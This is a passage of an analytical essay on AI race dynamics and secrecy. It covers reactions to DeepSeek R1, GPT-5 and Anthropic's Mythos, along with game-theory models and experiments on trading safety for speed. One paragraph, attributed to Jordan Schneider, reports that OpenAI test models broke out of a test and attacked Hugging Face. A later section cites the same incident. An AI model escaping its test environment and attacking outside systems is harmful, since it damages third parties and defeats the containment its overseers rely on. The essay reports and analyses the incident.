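Nobody can observe, either, what would have happened in 2024 if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself. The closest comparison is the ten months of rumours before the release, when no rival produced a similar model. But DeepSeek was improving its base models and training methods throughout that period, so it might have produced R1 in early 2025 without o1. Epoch AI notes that it is similarly hard to say what caused the broader speed-up of that time, because companies began using more computing power to answer questions, more reinforcement learning and written-out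 reasoning within the same few months.

Google, Baidu and High-Flyer were already spending heavily on large models or chips before ChatGPT, so their later spending can't all have been a reaction to it. Releases may have changed what these companies worked on, and how soon they launched it, more than how much they spent.

The record also leaves out the most successful secrets. If a company discovered something in 2023, told nobody and kept its lead, outsiders would have no release or copying to study. The known cases are secrets that leaked or that companies chose to reveal, so they probably make secrecy look less durable than it is.

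## How markets and governments reacted to DeepSeek and Claude Mythos

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 set off a sharp fall in American technology shares and calls for tighter chip controls. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and an American government that had dismissed AI safety began holding models back. Both episodes show how people react when a model is much stronger than they expected. But neither shows how people react to the discovery of a hidden model, because DeepSeek had already published its methods and scores, and Anthropic published its model's scores while keeping the model off the market.

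### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek built R1 on an ordinary language model called V3, which it released in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million of that and took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

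This figure covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excluded earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded staff costs and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

News coverage dropped most of these limits. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put the figure at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing o1, which would mean o1 cost roughly $110 million to $190 million. This compared one company's single training run with another's whole development effort. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, mentioned that the figure left out research costs, but attributed it to R1 and dated R1's release to December, so even a fairly careful account confused the two models.

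### The crash of 27 January

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January. By the following Monday, its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports, citing Forbes, that no company had ever lost so much value in one day. Shares also fell in companies that expected to profit from new data centres. That afternoon, the power company Vistra was down more than a quarter and its competitor Constellation a fifth.

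Investors seem to have feared that companies would need fewer chips. If they had expected the United States to respond with a crash programme, Nvidia should have gained, since it would have sold the chips. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that people thought "you can be a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains". If that were true, being first would be worth much less than it costs, and a shock of this kind would slow the leaders down.

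Executives made the opposite argument, which economists call the Jevons paradox, that making something cheaper to use can raise total spending on it. If the cost of an AI task falls to a tenth, spending on computing halves when customers buy five times as many tasks but doubles when they buy twenty times as many. Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted "exponentially more demand", according to VOA's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). He was defending a budget he had already set, but later growth in spending suggests he was closer to the truth than the sellers were.

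Donald Trump treated DeepSeek's R1 as both a reason to compete harder and a sign that AI could be built for less. *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told House Republicans American industry should be "laser-focused" on winning. The same day, he called a cheaper method "a positive" and hoped the United States could find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". David Sacks, his AI adviser, claimed that R1 proved Trump right to cancel Joe Biden's AI safety rules, although Trump had done so on 20 January, the day R1 came out and before the shock it caused. Sacks also argued that China had no similar restrictions, but Meyer pointed out that it had recently adopted extensive ones.

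OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the clearest promise to speed up. He called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* (2025). OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had already said in December that it was aiming for the end of January. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its model. DeepSeek clearly prompted this effort, which probably helped Meta catch up, but the effort was more about copying a published method than spending more or cutting safety work.

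### Spending plans from before the crash

The largest American technology companies reported their results over the next ten days, so their plans from before the crash can be compared with what they announced after it.

| Company | Spending plan | When announced |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion in the year to June 2025 | Early January, before the crash |
| OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (the Stargate project) | $100 billion, possibly rising to $500 billion over several years | 21 January, six days before |
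| Meta | Up to $65 billion in 2025, against $39.2 billion in 2024 | 24 January, three days before |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $75 billion in 2025, against $53 billion in 2024 | 4 February, eight days after |
| Amazon | Over $100 billion in 2025, against $77 billion in 2024 | 6 February, ten days after |

DeepSeek can't have caused the first three plans. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta's was already well above analysts' estimates when Mark Zuckerberg announced it. Alphabet and Amazon could in principle have raised their budgets in response, but a company can hardly plan tens of billions of dollars of data centres in a week. Amazon's chief executive attributed its increase to "significant signals of demand", and Google's chief executive said DeepSeek's techniques would increase demand.

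Combined spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose 63% in 2024, from $151 billion to $246 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). They forecast more than $320 billion for 2025, a rise of about 30%. After DeepSeek, the companies therefore still planned to increase spending quickly, but at a slower rate than in 2024. Microsoft told investors its spending would grow more slowly in the following financial year.

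Shareholders were pushing against higher spending. Alphabet's shares fell 8% after it announced in February 2025 that it would spend $75 billion that year, and an analyst at Emarketer wrote that DeepSeek could make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary". The companies went ahead, and a year later they raised their plans again. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Alphabet intended to double its spending in 2026 to nearly $185 billion and that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion. Doubling to $185 billion implies that Alphabet spent about $92 billion in 2025, well over the planned $75 billion. DeepSeek may have contributed to the increases, but by then the companies also had a year of new models and paying customers to consider.

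There is little evidence that the shock made the American companies spend more, but it did not make them spend less, even though many of their investors were asking them to cut back.

### Chip controls

The United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and Biden had tightened the rules just before leaving office. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to comply with them. After R1 came out, attention turned to whether the government should ban sales of the H20 to China too.

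That discussion was already under way. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in a report carried by Arab News that senior officials had been considering the idea for more than half a year and that "DeepSeek highlights it." On 29 January the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the national security adviser, urging a review and pointing out that DeepSeek had made extensive use of H20 chips. Two senators, one from each party, made a similar request in February.

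*Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cites a report that leading Chinese companies, expecting a ban, stockpiled $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The prospect of a ban therefore sped up the buying that the ban was meant to stop.

Feng and Allyn's sources said the controls were ready in early April, but that the White House shelved them after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's club and Nvidia promised new investments in American data centres. On 15 April, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China after all. Tech Policy Press reports that this would cost the company $5.5 billion that quarter. In July the administration abruptly eased the restriction, as Saleem reported on the technology site Wccftech. On 18 July the chairman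 of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter, arguing that Nvidia could make such chips on a scale its Chinese competitors couldn't match.

DeepSeek gave supporters of tighter controls a well-known example, which probably helped them in April. But a single dinner seems to have delayed the policy, which then lasted only three months. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer in January that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might take another year or two to really matter.

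In April 2025 the House committee published a report on DeepSeek. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it recommended that agencies "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI", partly by watching China's progress more closely. That was sensible advice, but in DeepSeek's case officials could have avoided the surprise by reading what the company published.

### Inattention and concealment

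DeepSeek published math scores for a preview version of R1 in November 2024. The V3 report, released a month later, described using models from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so readers could learn that R1 existed and was useful before anyone could download it. The two main designs that made V3 cheap to train and run came from V2, an earlier model that DeepSeek had also described publicly. Investors had all of this information by the end of December and sold four weeks later, after the app had become popular.

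Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) describes stock market investors suddenly noticing facts that were already known and misunderstanding others. Its reasons why people overrated R1 include the misleading cost figure, a well-made free app that showed the model's reasoning, and DeepSeek's decision to skip safety testing to move faster. Mowshowitz considered R1 a good model but still substantially behind the best.

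This matters for the argument over secrecy because people often cite DeepSeek as an example of strategic surprise. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union had also said publicly that it planned to launch a satellite, a parallel Andreessen may not have intended. The events of January 2025 can show how investors, companies and officials behave after a shock, but not whether hiding a model causes one.

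A hidden lead would probably cause a different kind of shock. Anyone who doubted DeepSeek's claims could read the papers and run the model, so people could correct the worst misunderstandings, though many never did. A rival that learned of a secret model from a leak or a stolen document would have much less to check. R1 also came from a follower catching up, which suggests that heavy spending produces only a short lead. That is a reason to spend less. If a leader turned out to be a year further ahead than anyone thought, rivals would learn that spending or some unknown method can produce a large lead, and Nvidia's shares might well rise.

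One withheld model may have added to the alarm. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. The people who panicked in January 2025 were comparing R1 with o1, which it roughly matched in mathematics, because o1 was the best American reasoning model they could use. OpenAI had already tested o3, which was better. Withholding a model can make a country's own public and politicians believe that a rival has caught up.

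The DeepSeek episode casts doubt on the idea that companies can prevent shocks by publishing test scores. DeepSeek published far more than scores, but this had little effect until the public could try the product. Regular disclosure would help only if someone in government had the job of reading it and enough standing for ministers to listen.

### GPT-5 and the calm of August 2025

OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over six months after the DeepSeek crash, had the opposite effect. Two days later Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that those who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were scoring about the same and kept overtaking each other. Axios' *David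 Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he welcomed competition between five American companies but conceded that the situation could change.

Sacks was judging from publicly available models, but companies can have similar public models even if one of them has a much better model internally. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad with a model it didn't plan to release for months. This was public evidence against his interpretation, but it seems to have influenced Washington less than a product that people could try and find disappointing.

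Mowshowitz made the fullest case that GPT-5 caused people to underrate progress. OpenAI had built it to be cheap enough to serve to a very large number of users. Altman said the company could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to offer it to everyone who would want it. The earlier releases of o1 and o3 had also made GPT-5 less surprising, so the step to it looked small even though the distance from GPT-4 was large. OpenAI also botched the launch, with usage limits and a faulty system for choosing which version of the model answered a question. Mowshowitz quoted a policy specialist in Washington who said that many people who barely used AI had been asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

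*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, from the newsletter Transformer, makes a similar argument. It warns that the worst result might be a false sense of security among people like Sacks, and notes that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. But it also reports METR's finding that AI agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that developers couldn't use without fixing it, so people who found the models less useful than the charts suggested had some justification.

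It's less clear that GPT-5 changed any policy. The Financial Times reported that analysts thought Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to promoting American chips and models abroad. Mowshowitz, who disliked that policy, pointed out that it was months old. The administration had already agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and had eased the H20 restriction in July. He called GPT-5 "the latest talking point" and concluded that "it changes nothing". In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The calm after GPT-5 may have made that easier to defend, but officials were already moving in that direction before the launch.

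A government that thinks AI is progressing slowly won't necessarily race less, though supporters of secrecy often assume it will. In 2025, American officials who doubted that AGI was close still treated AI as a race, but one for market share. They sold their main rival the chips it lacked, which can speed up the rival's progress even if that isn't the intent.

### An alarming model that few people could use

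The calm lasted about eight months, until Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not sell Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. The organisations in Project Glasswing would instead use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding new ones was unclear. The alarm therefore had a real basis, but most governments' main evidence was Anthropic's announcement.

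Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was enough to sharply reverse the American government's view of AI. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from the summer of 2026, Sebastian Mallaby calls 2025 "a dead year for safety" and says that as late as March 2026, Trump's officials would have thought it nuts to suggest they might hold back an American model for safety reasons. His guest, Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks they hadn't believed before Mythos that AI was anything out of the ordinary.

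Governments may have reacted more strongly to Mythos than to the mathematics olympiad result because hacking threatens them directly. The partners could also test the model on their own systems, so officials didn't have to rely entirely on Anthropic's word. Few other abilities would be as easy to demonstrate to outsiders without a public release.

Anthropic announced Mythos nine weeks before Claude Fable 5 went on sale. If it had kept Mythos secret, the government would have learned of the model's abilities nine weeks later. The government didn't use the extra time very well. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly denied creating a licensing system. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners,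 to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded in an October analysis that Washington had in effect created a licensing system.

Few people in government were equipped to judge the models. Schneider said CAISI, the American agency that tests AI models, had a budget of about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart had about $50 million. According to Mallaby, CAISI had gone through two leaders in three months. An agency that small would have struggled to assess even one company's models in 30 days.

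### What the restraint restrained

Almost all the restraint that followed Mythos applied to releasing models. Anthropic's staff had been using the first version since February and kept using it while the public waited. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the export controls may also have delayed Fable's use inside the company, but does not think they delayed development. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since a model of that level posed little risk of catastrophe and holding it back widened the gap. But it also says it is very possible that delaying releases is a first step towards delaying internal use or development. Anthropic did delay its next big training run in November, but its chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision, and nothing public connects it to Mythos.

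Competitors didn't visibly slow down either. Mallaby counted new models from all three leading American companies in one month that summer, along with several from China. Less than three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was strong enough to worry the government. Training and testing such a model takes months, so OpenAI must already have been close behind, and the announcement is very unlikely to have started its project. The announcement might have changed OpenAI's priorities or sped up the release, but there is no public evidence of that.

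China's official reaction is harder to judge. Schneider thinks its leaders still see AI as Trump's officials did before April, as an ordinary technology and an exciting source of growth. That summer Xi Jinping gave a major speech about making China the world's main provider of AI, which sounds more like a plan for exports than a response to a frightening weapon. The Chinese analyst who complained of "still sharpening our swords" was clearly alarmed, but he doesn't speak for the leadership. Beijing may also have reacted without announcing it, for example by spending more on cyberdefence or by spying more, and most of that wouldn't be visible within a few months. In the autumn of 1945, Soviet leaders said almost nothing publicly about the American bomb while they were running an enormous project to match it.

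Chinese developers were meanwhile catching up. Schneider estimated that their best models were 5 or 6 months behind after Moonshot released Kimi K3, down from 9 to 12 months behind two months earlier. He thought computing power mattered more in the long run, and that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much as China. Mythos can't explain the catch-up, since Moonshot must have begun work on K3 well before it could have reacted to the announcement. Estimates like his also compare Chinese models with American ones that are on sale, so when a company or government holds back the best American model, the measured gap shrinks even if Chinese developers make no progress. That can make them look more threatening than they are.

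An unreleased model can also cause alarm when its attack is mistaken for a foreign government's. That summer, according to Schneider, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which suspected China and called the FBI. Two days later, Hugging Face learned that the attack had come from OpenAI's test. Nobody acted on the mistake in those two days, and no source suggests that the government came close to blaming Beijing. But investigators who don't know what models exist inside AI companies are more likely to suspect a state, because until recently only states could have carried out such attacks.

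The government's handling of Mythos also gave companies a reason to say less about their models. Anthropic publicly disclosed its model's most worrying ability, and the government later forced even the safer version off the market. A competitor might conclude that it is better to describe a model's abilities vaguely. Schneider worries that coming second instead of first could cost a company hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports after the order, but outsiders can't tell whether other companies have become more guarded.

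## Whether developers take more risk when they cannot see each other's progress

If AI companies do become more guarded about their models, each will have to decide how much time to spend on safety without knowing how close its competitors are. The best-known finding from game theory is that developers take more risk when they know more about their rivals' progress, a result that informed Bostrom's doubts about openness on capabilities. Later work found that the effect depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race.

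### Giving up speed for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

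A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. How it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, which ranges from 0, where a rival's success is as good as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for three settings: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public. A company that hides its best AI model still knows how good it is, so the argument over secrecy is mostly about the difference between the last two settings.

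### A narrow lead and a wide one

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and the leader's capability is 1.0. If the follower's capability is 0.9 and both capabilities are public, the follower has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a score of 0.9. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the follower's capability is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

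Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. The formula for two teams at this enmity sets each team's safety at half its capability. The leader can't tell the two cases apart, so it chooses 0.5 in both, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Giving up safety is like bidding higher in a sealed-bid auction between two buyers, which makes winning more likely but leaves less profit. Publishing capabilities therefore makes this leader safer if its lead is more than 0.5, and less safe if its lead is smaller.

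Lower enmity lets the leader be safer with the same lead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 therefore gives a safety level of 0.2. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, and winning that way would be worth no more to it, so it has no reason to rush.

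The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues. The maximum capability is the most that the teams can differ in capability, on a scale where a team gains 1.0 by dropping all its precautions.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
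| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

At maximum enmity, publishing capabilities is never safer than hiding them, and it is much more dangerous when teams' capabilities can differ widely. When capabilities are hidden, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that happen to be close will both cut corners. Wide leads can't make up for this, because a team's safety level can't exceed 1, even if it leads by 3.0.

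The last row shows the opposite. When rivals dislike each other less, a team that can see it is behind is more willing to let the leader finish carefully, and publishing becomes the safer policy. Armstrong and his co-authors point out this exception but leave it out of their abstract, which says that more information increases the danger.

The finding that ignorance is safest applies when teams don't know even their own capability. The paper argued that this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That situation no longer describes companies that test every new model on many benchmarks. A company could still be unsure how far its current methods will take it, so some of this protective ignorance may remain.

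Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 33% if capabilities are private, and from 23% to 45% if they are public. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

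### When a small lead may not be enough

The example with a lead of 0.1 makes the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind often wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but replaced this assumption with a number they call decisiveness, which sets how likely a team with a small lead is to win.

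The leader's odds of winning are *e*^(decisiveness × lead) to 1, where the lead is the difference in scores. If decisiveness is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Armstrong's model is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

Suppose two equal rivals with an enmity of 1 both take every precaution, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. One of them considers cutting its safety to 0.9. At a decisiveness of 1, the cut raises its chance of winning to 52.5%, but a win is now worth 0.9, so its expected payoff falls to 0.47 and it keeps its precautions. At a decisiveness of 6, its chance of winning rises to 65% and its expected payoff to 0.58, so it makes the cut, and the other then does the same.

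Under the formula, two equal rivals at this level of enmity choose a safety level of 2 divided by decisiveness, capped at 1. They take every precaution if decisiveness is 2 or less, a third of them if it is 6, and a tenth if it is 20. So even two developers who know they are evenly matched may be careful if cutting corners would gain them little.

In the earlier two-team example, lowering decisiveness from infinity to 6 while keeping capabilities public reduces the chance of disaster from 90% to about 66% when the lead is narrow. When the lead is wide, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 20% to about 33%, because the follower now wins about one time in five and takes few precautions.

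Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public and private capabilities in a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Publishing was safer when decisiveness was below about 6, and hiding was safer above that. When capabilities are hidden, a weak developer can't tell that it is hopelessly behind, so it gambles, and its gambles succeed more often when decisiveness is low and luck matters more. But hiding isn't necessarily much safer above 6. With the same enmity and maximum capability, Armstrong's formulas give almost exactly the same chance of disaster under both policies at infinite decisiveness, about 49%.

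Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then greatly increased spending and went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

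Other historical cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it. The United States sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when both could see that they were only four months apart. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases also mostly show how fast states moved or how many weapons they built, whereas the model predicts the risk of an accident.

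Another version of the model makes the loser's safety matter too, because a team that isn't going to win may still run dangerous tests. If the overall risk depends on both teams, each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In the simulations, this raised the risk whether capabilities were public or hidden. Counting both teams' safety is more realistic for AI than the original assumption, since the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face caused harm without having won a race.

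In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively recommend making capabilities public in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They note that leading AI companies had been publishing results about capabilities while investing heavily in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. They also warn against relying much on any single model, including their own.

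### Laggards who don't know they are behind

In both models, a team decides only how to divide its effort between speed and safety, and it can't quit. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies the decision to quit in contests such as the Netflix Prize, which paid for a 10% improvement in Netflix's film recommendations. Its model leaves out safety, but it shows how hiding a leader's progress affects how hard a rival works.

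Two competitors must each complete two stages, and the first to finish both wins the prize. Suppose a year of full effort costs 1, the first stage takes a year on average, the second takes half a year, and the prize is 1.8. If the laggard sees that the leader has finished the first stage, it expects to spend another year, at a cost of 1, to catch up. It would then have an even chance at the prize, worth 0.9, minus an average of 0.25 for the remaining work, which leaves 0.65. That is less than the cost of catching up, so the laggard quits.

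If progress is hidden, the laggard doesn't know that it should quit. In the model, with these numbers, both competitors work at full effort for nearly seven months. By then each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has finished the first stage. Any competitor still on that stage then cuts its effort to 60% but doesn't stop. Hiding the leader's success therefore keeps a competitor in a race it would otherwise have left. If the prize were above 2.5, the laggard would stay and work at full effort even if it knew it was behind.

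The result is different early in a contest, when nobody knows whether the goal is achievable. One competitor's progress encourages the other, as in the demonstration effect, and a visible lack of progress discourages both. Bimpikis and colleagues compared hiding progress with showing it, for the same expected prize money and with a final prize large enough to keep a competitor known to be behind working. Hiding progress made it more likely that someone would eventually finish, but a contest with visible progress finished sooner if it finished at all.

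A sponsor who wants the most work from competitors can often do better by keeping progress secret for a while and then announcing it than by always disclosing it or always hiding it. Competitors who have fallen behind keep working during the silence, and if nobody has pulled ahead, everyone has reason to continue after the announcement. This complicates the case for having companies disclose their progress every few months to calm the race. Regular updates would reduce shocks, but they may also keep rivals working hard.

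Leading AI companies, however, don't seem close to quitting. Google kept spending while its models trailed GPT-4, and a company can still earn billions with the second-best model. Bimpikis's result probably matters more for smaller developers, or for governments deciding whether to fund a national project.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which advanced them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds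 on average.

The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who made three Unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

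The results supported none of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players in the 90% group to be more careful than those in the 60% group, but both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task weren't more likely to choose Unsafe either. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. It differed from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

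The rules help explain why even a 90% maximum risk didn't make players much more cautious. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player could make one Unsafe move in nine rounds and win outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback. This would earn the player about 99 units on average, compared with 59 each if both always played Safe.

The clearest pattern in later choices was that players copied each other. Suppose a player in a level race had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time. The main analysis implies that this would rise to about 65% if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, which would look like copying. The preregistered analysis allows for this and puts the figure at about 57%, with a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

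The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, being a full step ahead lowers the chance of an Unsafe move from 50% to about 43%, but only when both players had just played Safe. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so confirming them would require a new experiment.

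Players in the experiment saw each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk in every round. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to knowing that they are behind or that a rival is choosing Unsafe, but it can't show whether secrecy makes them more careful. If progress were hidden, players would have nothing to copy, which might make them safer, or they might assume that rivals were ahead or choosing Unsafe and choose Unsafe too.

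Players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, which also suggests that it matters what companies reveal. Teams in Armstrong's model see each other's capabilities, but these players also saw whether their opponent was being careful. If companies behave similarly, publishing evidence of safety work could encourage rivals to do more of it, even if publishing test scores makes them hurry.

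In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. The models often repeated the rules correctly but lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and they differed widely in how they responded to rivals. Simulations like this are cheap, but they can't yet replace experiments with people.

### How the models fit AI in 2026

The simulation's decisiveness threshold of 6 is easier to judge in months. If taking every precaution would delay a developer by six months, as in Bostrom's example, then at a decisiveness of 6 a developer one month ahead wins 73% of the time and a developer two months ahead wins 88% of the time. The maximum capability of 1.44 means that developers can be up to about nine months apart, which is reasonably close to the gaps between leading companies. Publishing capabilities is safer if developers with small leads win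 less often than these percentages, and hiding capabilities is safer if they win more often.

AI releases so far make it hard to believe that a lead of a month or two has been as decisive as Armstrong's model assumes. Google went from trailing GPT-4 to leading Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek soon matched o1 in mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because these are public models and no company has won the kind of final prize that the theory describes.

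The AI race may be becoming more decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect a race to be more decisive when developers can predict what extra effort will achieve, and AI companies can now forecast some of their progress from computing power. A company that uses a better internal model for its research may also pull further ahead each month, though the gap in months shouldn't grow if every leading company speeds up equally. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic's speed-up, so it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

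*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause. In the model, racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. A pause makes sense under more conditions when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. A series of public breakthroughs could therefore make a pause harder by removing that uncertainty, even if both states already knew the size of the gap between them.

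The time and effort that safety requires may influence developers' risk-taking more than secrecy does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Anthropic's delay of its pretraining supports the idea that precautions take time, though some safety work also makes a model more reliable and easier to sell.

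Suppose full precautions would take five years instead of six months, which is closer to Lifland's view. If developers are still at most nine months apart, no one's lead is long enough for more than a small part of those precautions. Armstrong's formulas then give about a 95% chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or hidden. On those assumptions, neither secrecy nor openness helps much unless developers agree to slow down.

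The models also leave out some of the main effects of disclosure. They fix the number of competitors and their resources, so a public success can't draw in new competitors or investment, as ChatGPT did. Publishing capabilities could therefore be the better choice in a model with two competitors but the wrong choice in practice if it would bring in three more. The models also assume that rivals see a company's progress either always or never, when in practice they see it late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model of AI competition, includes such a deployment lag.

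### What researchers would need to measure

To estimate decisiveness, researchers could check how often the leading company is still ahead a year later. If companies with a three-month lead keep it 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they keep it 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and decisiveness is more than five times as high. The comparison should use internal models, because a company that releases late can appear to have lost a lead it still has. Researchers would also need to estimate how many months of progress a company would lose by taking full precautions, since the threshold depends on it.

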